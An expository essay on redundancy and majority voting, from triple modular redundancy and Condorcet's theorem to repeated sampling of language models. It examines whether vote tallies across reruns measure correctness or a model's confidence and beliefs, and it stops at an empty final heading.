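# Whether redundant copies of a system can ground claims about its internal states

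## Copies, votes and internal states

Redundancy, in engineering, is the duplication of a part so that the failure of one copy does not stop the whole machine. Some aircraft carry three flight-control computers, and a voting mechanism passes on whatever at least two of them output. Users of language models, the programs behind chatbots, have adopted a similar method. They ask a model the same question many times and keep the most common answer, which also gives them a tally of how many copies agreed. Researchers use the tally to estimate how often the answers are right. Some also use it to estimate how confident the system is or what it believes, which are claims about its internal states rather than its answers.

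Take a simple case. Someone puts the same yes-or-no question to a system 100 times, starting it afresh each time so that no attempt can build on an earlier one. The system answers yes 70 times and no 30 times. The 70 might show any of these things:

- Yes is the right answer.
- The system tends to answer yes to this question, about seven times in ten.
- The system is 70% confident that the answer is yes.
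- In 70 of the runs the system believed that the answer was yes, and in the other 30 it believed that the answer was no.

Suppose a system answers the same question in 100 runs and says yes in 70 of them. That rate might hold over any number of further runs, and yes might still be wrong. If we call the system 70% confident, we attribute the same half-decided state to all 100 runs and treat each answer as a matter of chance. If we instead say that 70 runs believed the answer was yes and 30 disbelieved it, we attribute a settled opinion to each run. The two descriptions can hardly both be true of the same runs, yet either would fit the tally.

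Published studies often mix these readings in their wording. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) puts each multiple-choice question to a model ten times and classes the model as SURE of its answer when nine or ten of the answers match, but warns that SURE does not mean correct. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) computes a "confidence" score from the spread of repeated answers to clinical questions and treats it as a measure of how stable the answers are. Both procedures measure only stability, which is a pattern in behaviour, although "sure" and "confident" describe states of mind.

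### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units. The connections between units have strengths, called weights, that come from training and stay fixed while people use the model. The network takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the network. This repeats until the answer is complete. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08.

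Whoever runs the model also chooses a setting called temperature. The network produces a raw score for each token, and the program divides every score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the textbook example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At 100, the four words are equally likely, and near zero, the program picks the most likely token every time.

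Two runs on the same text therefore start with the same probabilities. They diverge at the first draw that comes out differently, and from there each run continues from its own earlier output. If the model answers in one word, only one draw matters. Many current models first produce intermediate reasoning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a chain of thought. A yes at the end of such a chain may come after hundreds of draws, and the text before it may differ from run to run.

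### Three kinds of copy

So far "copy" has covered several things. An exact copy is a duplicate that is in the same internal state as the original at the moment of copying. If you photocopy a half-finished crossword and give the copy to a friend, both sheets have the same filled-in squares, including any mistakes, and differ only in what each of you writes afterwards. The classic example in computing is fork, the operation a running program on a Unix-like operating system uses to duplicate itself. The Open Group's standard *fork* requires the new process to be an exact copy of the old one apart from a list of exceptions, so even this copy is exact only in stated respects. For instance, the new process has its own identification number, and its clock for processor time starts at zero. If the program was doing several things in parallel, only the strand that called fork continues in the copy.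 The two processes then run independently. The contents of memory carry over, so a program that picked a random number and stored it before the fork will have the same number in both processes.

A rerun starts the same system again from the same point with fresh randomness, so only the random draws and their consequences differ. Two games of backgammon share the rules and the opening position but have different dice rolls. The program that picks a random number will probably pick a different one when restarted. The 100 questions in the example are reruns, and so are 100 new conversations with one language model that all open with the same prompt.

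Reruns of a model can also differ when nobody has added randomness. At temperature zero the program always takes the most likely token, so reruns should be identical. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He asked a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero to tell him about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next one, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Computers round off as they add, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server changes that order with the number of requests it is handling at once, including other people's. When He fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

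A separate build is another system written or trained for the same task, and its internal workings may differ throughout. Two accountants who each prepare a tax return from the same receipts are an everyday example. In computing, several teams sometimes write programs independently to one specification, hoping that the programs won't all make the same mistake. Two companies' language models sitting the same exam are also separate builds, with different weights and usually different designs. They share the task and whatever their makers had in common, such as training text. If the 100 answers had come from 100 separate builds, the 70 would be a survey result and could not measure any single system's tendency or confidence.

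### What the tally measures

Reruns of one system have an answer distribution: the probability of each answer when someone reruns the system on one question under fixed settings. The most probable answer is the mode of the distribution. The tally is only an estimate of it. If the probability of yes is exactly 0.7 and the runs are independent, most batches of 100 will contain between 65 and 75 yeses, and small batches stray much further. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses batches of five. For each answer v it counts the number of runs f(v) that gave that answer and divides by the number of runs N:

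p(v) = f(v) / N

The paper's measure of consistency is the largest of these shares, which ranges from 1/N, when every run gives a different answer, to 1, when all runs agree. A system that answers yes with probability 0.7 would give five yeses in five runs about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), and so appear perfectly consistent.

It also matters whether the quantity being estimated is well-defined, meaning that the stated system and procedure fix its value and no arbitrary choice, such as how to label the parts, can change it. The share of the 100 runs that answered yes is well-defined, but the "average answer" is not, because it depends on how the answers are scored. The average is 0.7 if yes counts as 1 and no as 0, but 0.3 if the scores are swapped, and nothing about the system favours either scoring.

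A less obvious failure is the phrase "how often the model answers yes", which leaves out the temperature. Suppose a model can answer only yes or no, and answers yes 70% of the time at temperature 1. With the same weights and question, it answers yes about 84% of the time at temperature 0.5 and about 60% at temperature 2. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point to other choices that also change the probabilities. The program may sample only from the few most likely tokens, which makes the answers more uniform. Asking "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" instead of "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" can also shift the probabilities, even though the two questions mean the same thing. The probability of yes is well defined once the wording, temperature and sampling method are fixed, but it is a fact about the model under those settings.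 It may or may not also reflect something about the model that stays the same when the settings change.

### Internal states, beliefs and credences

An internal state is a condition a system is in, rather than something it outputs. Examples include the contents of a program's memory and the pattern of activity in a neural network while it processes a text. Most internal states, such as the position of a clock's gears, have nothing to do with belief.

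Belief is a narrower notion. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define it as the attitude of regarding something as true. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes occurrent beliefs, which are at the front of a person's mind, from standing beliefs, which are not. Some prompts bring up standing beliefs more easily than others. Someone who has not thought about birds all week may still believe that they are cute. A person can therefore hold a belief without showing it in their behaviour, which is one reason to want indirect evidence about beliefs.

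Belief in this sense does not come in degrees. Jackson's *The relationship between belief and credence* lists three options: believing a proposition, disbelieving it, or withholding belief. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainty that the proposition is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. Titelbaum's *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* treats "credence", "degree of belief" and "degree of confidence" as names for the same attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* gives the example of Sophia, who believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria more strongly than she believes that it has more people than Budapest. Philosophers have several incompatible accounts of how belief and credence are related. The difference matters in practice for the 100 answers, because "70% confident" reports a credence, while "70 runs believed yes" reports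 beliefs.

A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses as information about it. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but they are not a representation because the tree doesn't use them as information about its age. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends with the temperature of the room, and the bend switches the heating on and off. The thermostat uses the information the bend carries, so the bend is a very simple representation, though few people would call it a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though, probably most philosophers of mind accept that a typical belief involves having a representation with the same content somewhere in the head or mind.

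### From agreement to correctness, and from agreement to an internal state

A tally of answers across copies of a system establishes something about how often those answers are right. Whether the same tally can also support claims about what the system believes, represents or has privately chosen is a separate question.

Agreement among copies can be used to infer that their answer is correct. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, gives conditions under which this inference works, but those conditions can fail. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, notes that repeated answers may agree because the system reliably solves the problem or because it reliably makes the same mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often models repeat the same mistake, using 265,000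 answers that members of a graduate computing course had collected from three OpenAI models in the GPT-4.1 family, in batches of 50 answers to the same question. On a set of very hard science questions with four options each, GPT-4.1 itself gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the batches. In 48% of those high-agreement batches, that answer was wrong. A smaller model in the family agreed with itself less often and was right slightly more often. Agreement correlated with correctness for every model and test that Ding examined, but only weakly.

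Researchers also infer a model's internal state from agreement among its answers. Keeling and Street describe the usual form of this inference, in which a model that names David Fincher in 95 of 100 independent answers to the question of who directed *Fight Club* is taken to have a credence of around 95% that he did. Alternatives include asking the model to put a number on its confidence and reading off the probability that it assigns to the word "True". Keeling and Street argue that scientists who use these methods generally mean the result literally, as a description of how confident the model is. Part of the motive is that developers want models to report their uncertainty truthfully, and to check this they would need to know the uncertainty independently of the report.

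Ding could check the answers against an answer key. No such key exists for a model's credences, so the second inference, from the tally to those credences, needs an account of how the internal state would produce the tally and some reason to think that a different state would not have produced it just as well.

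## What a majority vote establishes

The simplest vote has three units and a yes-or-no question. A unit can be anything that gives an answer, such as a circuit, a juror or one run of a language model. Suppose that each unit is right with probability p and that the units err independently, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The majority is right if all three units are right, or if exactly two are. All three are right with probability p³. Any particular pair is right while the third unit is wrong with probability p²(1 − p), and there are three such pairs. The majority is therefore right with probability

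p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

If three independent units are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. When each unit is right 90% of the time, this is 3(0.81) − 2(0.729) = 0.972, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. When each is right only 40% of the time, it is 3(0.16) − 2(0.064) = 0.352, which is worse than using one unit. The vote changes the probability of a right answer by p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is a gain when p is above one half and a loss when p is below it.

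Engineers call this arrangement triple modular redundancy. The Czechoslovak computer SAPO used it in the 1950s, and many satellites use it now.

### Condorcet's theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet extended the argument to larger groups in 1785. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) gives Condorcet's conditions: the question has an objectively correct answer, each voter does better than chance, and the voters' errors are independent. If the voters are also equally accurate, a majority is right more often than any single voter, and larger groups are right more often than smaller ones. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1.

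If independent voters are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote among 3 of them is right with probability 0.648, among 11 with probability 0.753, and among 101 with probability about 0.98. If they are each right 40% of the time, the probability falls as the group grows, from 0.352 to 0.247 to about 0.02. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives an upper limit of exp(−2n(p − ½)²) on the probability that the majority is wrong, for an odd number n of independent voters who are each right with probability p above one half. With p = 0.6 and 501 voters, this limit is below 1 in 20,000.

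When a question has more than two possible answers, the most common answer wins, so the right answer needs only to be more probable than each wrong one. Suppose a voter picks the right answer 40% of the time and each of two wrong answers 30% of the time. Most votes will be wrong, but in a large enough group the right answer will still come first. Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, observed this effect with small language models answering open-ended questions. Voting sometimes did better than a simple right-or-wrong calculation predicted, because the errors were spread over many wrong answers.

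Unequal voters are a harder case because a weak majority can outvote a strong minority. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) tested triple modular redundancy with three different models: GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In the harder of two test conditions, the best model failed in none of 70 trials, the middle one in 7 of 69, the weakest in 30 of 70, and the majority vote in 1 of 70. Voting protected the system against its weakest model but did not clearly match the best model alone.

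### When the voter can fail

Something has to count the votes, and it can fail as well. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the effect in lectures that he gave in 1952 and published in 1956. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, supposed that each unit is wrong with probability η and that the voter reports the opposite of the true majority with probability ε. The result is then wrong with probability

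ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If three units are each wrong 10% of the time, a perfect voter reduces the error rate to 2.8%. With a voter that fails 1% of the time, the error rate is 3.7%. With one that fails 8% of the time, it is 10.4%, which is worse than a single unit with no voter.

Better units cannot fix this, because every answer passes through the voter last. As long as one part delivers the final output, the system is wrong at least as often as that part fails. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, raising the voter's assumed failure rate from zero to 10% increased the three-model system's estimated failure rate from 3–6% to 13–16%. Engineers usually accept a single voter because a circuit that compares three signals is far simpler than the computers that produce them, but the designers of the Saturn rockets' guidance computer triplicated the voters too.

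### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Von Neumann wanted to know whether a long computation could be reliable if every part of the machine, including the voters, sometimes failed. It cannot be reliable without some form of correction. His example was a memory element that holds one bit by sending it round a loop and flips it with probability ε on each pass. After s passes, the bit is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s. If ε is 0.5%, this is 68% after 100 passes and barely over 50% after 500.

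His first remedy was to use three copies of the machine and take a majority vote on their results, and to do the same for each smaller machine inside it. This controls the errors, but every additional step in the computation roughly triples the number of parts. A computation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts.

His second remedy, which he called multiplexing, is far cheaper. It works as follows:

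1. Replace each wire with a bundle of N wires that all ought to carry the same signal. If at least 93% of the wires are on, the bundle means yes. If at most 7% are on, it means no. Anything in between counts as a malfunction.
2. Replace each logic gate with N gates working side by side. Each gate takes one wire from each incoming bundle and feeds one wire of the outgoing bundle. This is the computing stage. Errors can add up here: if 3% of the wires are wrong in each of two incoming bundles, about 6% may be wrong in the outgoing one.
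3. Pass the outgoing bundle through a restoring stage. Split every wire into three, shuffle all the wires, and feed them in threes to majority gates. If a fraction α of the wires was wrong before, about 3α² − 2α³ will be wrong afterwards, by the three-voter formula. An error of 6% becomes about 1%.
4. Send the restored bundle to the next computing stage, and repeat.

The three wires from one split always carry the same signal, so without the shuffle, a majority gate could receive three copies of a wrong signal and could not correct it.

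The gates in the restoring stage fail too, so the stage adds errors as well as removing them. If the gates fail too often, it adds more than it removes, and no bundle is large enough to help. Von Neumann calculated that each gate must fail less than 1.07% of the time in a version of the design built entirely from one type of two-input gate. Below that threshold, larger bundles reduce the error very quickly. If gates fail 0.5% of the time, the probability that one complete stage malfunctions is about 3% with bundles of 1,000 wires and a few in ten billion with bundles of 10,000. He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors.

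That was impractical in 1952, but the redundancy needed grows slowly with the size of the machine. Gacs and Reif (1988) summarise the result that a circuit of unreliable components can replace a circuit of n perfect ones if its size grows in proportion to n log n. They add that any information a computer stores, even briefly, decays unless something actively maintains it.

### Why voting at every stage achieves more

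Suppose a computation has 100 steps, each step is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and a single wrong step makes the final yes-or-no answer wrong. One run is right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If we run the whole computation three times and take a majority vote on the final answers, the chance of a right answer falls to about 30%, because each run is right less than half the time.

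If we instead do each step three times and vote before going on to the next, each step is right with probability 0.9997, and all 100 are right with a probability of about 97%. Both methods carry out 300 steps, not counting the votes, and differ only in when the votes take place. When the vote comes at the end, an error at any step spoils the whole run, so errors in two runs are enough to lose the vote even if they fall on different steps. Voting at every step fails only if two errors fall on the same step.

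The advantage can be larger in practice, because errors tend to lead to more errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that, in long tasks carried out by language-model agents, one wrong step made the next 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. A vote at each step can remove a mistake before later steps build on it.

A vote at the end can still work if the wrong final answers are scattered and there are enough runs for the right one to get the most votes. A long computation needs an enormous number of runs, though, because almost every run contains an error. Voting at each step scales much better. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that the number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, provided the right output leads every wrong one by a fixed margin at every step.

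### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to a language model. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Earlier experiments had asked models to write out the whole solution at once, and success rates collapsed beyond five or six disks.

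Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a relatively small model that does not produce long reasoning before it answers, and called it separately for every move. In each call, they gave it the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for one move and the resulting position. A program discarded any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such responses were more often wrong. It kept collecting answers to the same step until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

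If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the first to lead by k votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 0.999, roughly the model's rate for short responses, a million-step solution would contain about a thousand errors without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of no errors, and requiring a lead of three gives about 99.9%. In the actual run, every move was correct.

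The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and the researchers checked this by running the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps. No step was wrong both times. But one step in the full run needed 18 votes. The paper prints wrong responses for this step in which the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and tried to put disk 13 on top of disk 2. Two of these responses proposed the same illegal move but described the resulting position differently, so the program counted them as votes for different answers. Splitting the votes made it easier for the right answer to pull ahead, although both errors came from the same misreading.

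In a follow-up paper, *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found where step-by-step voting stops working. They tested it on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces have to change places. Voting raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 14% to 76% with 11 pieces a side, but the rate with voting was only 16% with 12 a side, although that solution is just 168 moves long. Most steps were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. More votes on those steps made the wrong move more likely to win, as Condorcet's theorem implies when each voter is right less than half the time. Pushkin and Abbé's alternative method solved 56% of the 12-a-side puzzles. Whenever the votes disagreed, it made the model work out several moves ahead and pooled predictions that started from neighbouring positions.

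*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) fits the million-step system into a general theory of agent networks, in which checking each subtask can keep the error rate near zero however deep the task is. The failures on Checkers Jumping show that this depends on every step being easy enough. A 99% average success rate across steps would not help if the model nearly always got one step wrong.

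### Identical copies and pairs

Voting cannot correct an error that every unit makes. A deterministic program always produces the same output from the same starting state and input, so two exact copies will agree even on inputs the program gets wrong, unless the hardware malfunctions. Some safety-critical computers therefore run two copies in step and compare their outputs. A mismatch reveals a physical fault, such as a bit flipped by radiation, but the comparison cannot reveal a mistake in the program.

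Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, showed one image 10,000 times to a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits and got the same output every time. They then decided not to test a pair of identical networks because they expected it to reveal only random hardware errors. A majority vote over reruns of a language model can remove mistakes caused by unlucky sampling, but not a mistake the model makes in most of its runs.

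Doran and Reif tested pairs of different networks. In one pair, one network was right on 98.40% of the test images and the other on 99.58%. The two agreed on the right digit for 98.23% of the images and on the same wrong digit for 0.19%. They disagreed on the remaining 1.58%, which the researchers classed as undecided. The agreed answers contained fewer errors than either network made alone, but some images were left without an answer.

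When two units disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Sailors who used chronometers to find their longitude had a rule to take one or three to sea, never two. Suppose two units answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 90% of the time, independently. They will agree 82% of the time, and an answer they agree on has a nearly 99% chance of being right. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so there is no basis for choosing between them until a third unit breaks the tie.

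### What the derivation takes for granted

In all these formulas, p is a correctness rate, the probability that an answer matches a standard set outside the system. Engineers call it reliability. The rules of the Towers of Hanoi determine the right move at every step, so Meyerson and colleagues could measure p before the main run and check the result afterwards. Doran and Reif had the correct label for every image. Aksu defines the standard as a function, called a "correctness oracle", that assigns a set of acceptable answers to each problem.

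The votes cannot supply the standard for judging whether they are correct. Three independent units that are each right 90% of the time are unanimous on 73% of yes-or-no questions, and so are three that are each right 10% of the time. Yet the majority is right 97.2% of the time in the first group and 2.8% of the time in the second. Von Neumann's restoring stage similarly moves a bundle of wires towards whichever signal most of them already carry, so if more than half are wrong, it makes nearly all of them wrong.

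The derivation also refers only to outputs. Suppose one unit tests whether a number is divisible by three by adding up its digits, while another looks the number up in a stored list. Each then passes its answer through a faulty component that reverses it 10% of the time. If the faults are independent, a majority vote of three units is right with probability 0.972, whether the units are all of the first kind, all of the second or a mixture. The result depends on how often each combination of units fails, not on how the units arrive at their answers. Aksu deliberately sets aside how the units work, so that the same laws cover a person, a learned model or an exact algorithm. Von Neumann likewise called his components neurons but remarked that they might equally well have been called electrical relays.

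Von Neumann's bundles also show that a share of votes has no fixed meaning as an internal state. Its meaning depends on how the rest of the machine uses it. If 60% of the wires in a bundle are on, that counts as a malfunction in his multiplexed machine, not as 60% confidence in a yes. Later in the same lectures he considers another kind of machine, in which the fraction of active wires stands for a number between 0 and 1. There, 60% would be an ordinary signal for 0.6.

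The system that answered yes in 70 of 100 runs is correct on that question about 70% of the time if the right answer is yes, and about 30% of the time if it is no. A majority of 101 new runs would almost certainly answer yes in either case. Given an outside standard of correctness, independent errors and the voter's failure rate, the derivation establishes how often the voted output is correct on questions of that kind. This rate is a property of the whole arrangement of units and voter, and it would be the same whether or not the units held beliefs, as long as they made the same errors.

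## Shared errors and the answer a vote converges to

The voting formulas assume that copies err independently. If two copies are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong together 1% of the time. Real copies often do worse, because a misleading question or a gap in shared training can trip several of them at once. Error correlation measures how much more often copies fail together than independent systems would. For two copies that are each wrong with probability e, it is

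ρ = (P(both wrong) − e²) / (e(1 − e))

The correlation ρ between two copies' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the copies are always right or wrong together. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time and both are wrong 1.9% of the time, ρ is 0.1.

Correlated errors set a minimum error rate for a vote. Suppose that in 20% of cases all the copies share a single outcome, right or wrong, and that in the other 80% they err independently. Each copy is still wrong 10% of the time, but a vote among three is now wrong 4.2% of the time instead of 2.8%. Adding copies can't bring this below 2%, the share of cases in which all the copies share a wrong outcome. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) uses a minimum of this kind, ρ times the error rate of one copy, to compare running many copies in parallel with letting one copy think for longer on the same computing budget. In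 its model, the parallel copies eventually do better if their minimum error rate is lower than the rate the single copy approaches as its thinking time grows without limit.

### Separately written programs

One way to avoid shared errors is to vote over programs that different teams have written for the same task. Computer scientists proposed this in the late 1970s under the name N-version programming. The method works as well as the formulas predict only if programs written independently also fail independently.

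Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested this assumption directly. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases. Each case required 241 yes-or-no results, and a program failed the case if it crashed or if any result differed from that of a heavily tested reference program.

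The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such cases, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post. On two of the 1,255 cases, eight programs failed at once. A program from Irvine failed on 936 cases, including all 323 on which a program from Virginia failed. If these two programs had failed independently, they would probably not have failed together even once.

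Some of the students made the same mistakes. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one of them measured the angle at one of the points but forgot that a straight line can give an angle of either 0° or 180°. One program with this fault failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Programs can also share a fault without often failing together. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. That fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but two or more of them failed on the same case only eight times.

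About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing may remove one-off slips more easily than common misconceptions. They did not blame the specification, which they had revised after an earlier experiment. They concluded only that N-version programming might still work, but less well than the independence assumption predicts, and that other applications might give different results. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some of these critics had misdescribed it.

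### Programs written by language models

Language models have made it cheap to write several versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to coding agents built on 23 different models and asked each for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200-case entry test. In a million random cases, there were 429 on which two or more of the 48 failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous, although Knight and Leveson had seen no ambiguity behind the shared faults in their own experiment.

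Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures over the million cases from 387 for a single program to 131, averaged over all 17,296 possible trios. With independent failures, the average trio would have failed less than once. Since 11,844 of the trios never failed, the other 5,452 must have averaged about 416 failures, which is no better than the average single program. A trio gains little if two of its members share a fault, because those two outvote the third.

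In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with 12 models, 224 programming-contest problems, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, independent failures would overlap on about F₁F₂/T tests. Averaged across problems, the overlap was significantly larger than this for 66% of pairs on ordinary inputs and 72% on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values.

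A majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if their errors had been independent. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Mixing models helped more than mixing programming languages, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. Even so, the best combination of two models reached 0.97, below the 0.98 that one of them reached alone.

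Nogueira and colleagues also examined roughly 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem, the programs had to find which values on a grid were connected. The 34 partly correct programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring the grid's layout. Comparing only the failed tests would have made these programs look more diverse than they were. The study did not include the largest models of its time, so its figures may not apply to stronger ones.

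### How much a correlated sample is worth

Correlation also makes a success rate harder to estimate. A survey of 100 people from 20 households tells a pollster less than a survey of 100 unrelated people, because members of a household tend to think alike. The same correction applies to repeated answers. Suppose that each of n answers is right with probability s and that every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the number of right answers then contains n terms of s(1 − s), one for each answer, and n(n − 1) terms of ρs(1 − s), one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share that is right:

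s(1 − s)[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

An independent sample would have the same variance if its size were

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If each pair of answers has correlation ρ, the effective sample size of n answers is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.1, 100 answers have an effective sample size of about 9, and 1,000 answers have one of 9.9. However many answers are added, it cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here. If the true success rate is 70%, an estimate from 100 independent answers has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, while an estimate from 100 of these correlated answers has a standard error of 15 points.

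The right value of ρ depends on what one wants to estimate, as *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows with logs from earlier experiments. In one set of logs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answered each of a group of grade-school mathematics problems 10,000 times. Some problems were much easier for it than others, so two answers to the same problem tended to be right or wrong together, with a correlation of 0.47. For estimating the model's accuracy on problems of this kind, 10,000 answers to one problem therefore give about as much information as two independent answers.

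For a single problem, the difficulty is fixed, so this source of correlation disappears. Bay and Yearick looked for remaining correlation in five sessions of 256 attempts per problem by an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and found only 0.0007. So 100 reruns of one question can be nearly 100 independent observations of how the system tends to answer it, but they provide very little evidence of how good the system is at such questions. *More Agents, More Reliable?* warns of the same problem in its own data, 267 usable runs on nine chemicals, where the effective sample size could be anywhere from 9 to 267.

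The effective sample size determines how precisely a sample estimates a success rate, but not which answer wins a vote. Even when reruns of one question have almost no correlation, so that each counts fully toward the effective sample size, the wrong answer can still win.

### Why the vote returns the mode

Researchers call it self-consistency voting when a program samples several reasoned answers from one model and returns the most common. Suppose that a question has three possible answers, and that on each rerun the model gives

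- A, which is wrong, with probability 0.45;
- B, which is right, with probability 0.35;
- C, which is wrong, with probability 0.20.

As the number of runs grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, by the law of large numbers. A's share approaches 0.45 and B's approaches 0.35, so A wins. In n runs, A's expected lead over B is 0.10n votes, and the standard deviation of the lead is about 0.89√n. With 100 runs, the expected lead is 10 votes and the standard deviation is about 9, so B has some chance of winning. With 1,000 runs, the expected lead is 100 votes and the standard deviation is about 28, so B almost never wins.

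| Number of runs | Chance that B appears at least once | Chance that B wins the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 73% | 34% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | about 13% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | about 0.02% |

(These figures assume that the program breaks ties at random.)

The argument works for any answer distribution with a single most probable answer. As the number of runs grows, the vote converges to the mode, whether the mode is right or wrong. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, call voting a "mode amplifier" and prove that the convergence is exponentially fast. If the mode is a wrong answer with probability u and the right answer has probability v, the right answer wins a vote of n runs with probability at most

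(1 − (√u − √v)²)ⁿ

In the example, this limit is about 0.2% at 1,000 runs. The true probability is lower still.

The winning answer depends on how a model's errors are spread as well as how often it is right. A second model might also give the right answer 35% of the time, but spread the remaining 65% over thirteen wrong answers with 5% each. With 100 runs, the right answer would almost certainly win, because each wrong answer is much rarer.

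### Finding a right answer without selecting it

The middle column of the table keeps rising while the right-hand column falls. Researchers call the quantity in the middle column coverage, meaning the chance that at least one attempt is right, or the share of problems for which at least one is. High coverage is valuable when something, such as a program's tests or a proof checker, can recognise a right answer. Without such a check, someone looking at the 100 answers would have no reason to prefer B to A or C.

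Bay and Yearick measured the gap with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH-500, 500 competition problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. With 256 attempts, at least one was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%. The vote reached this level by about 64 attempts and then barely improved. On the grade-school problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 77% right in single attempts and 87% by voting. With 10,000 attempts, it found the right answer at least once on essentially every problem.

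Voting greatly improved accuracy in both cases, mainly because wrong answers tended to be scattered. The small model got only 20% of the MATH-500 problems right in more than half of its attempts. More than half of the problems that voting solved were therefore ones the model usually got wrong, but where the right answer was still more common than any single wrong answer.

### How often a wrong answer wins

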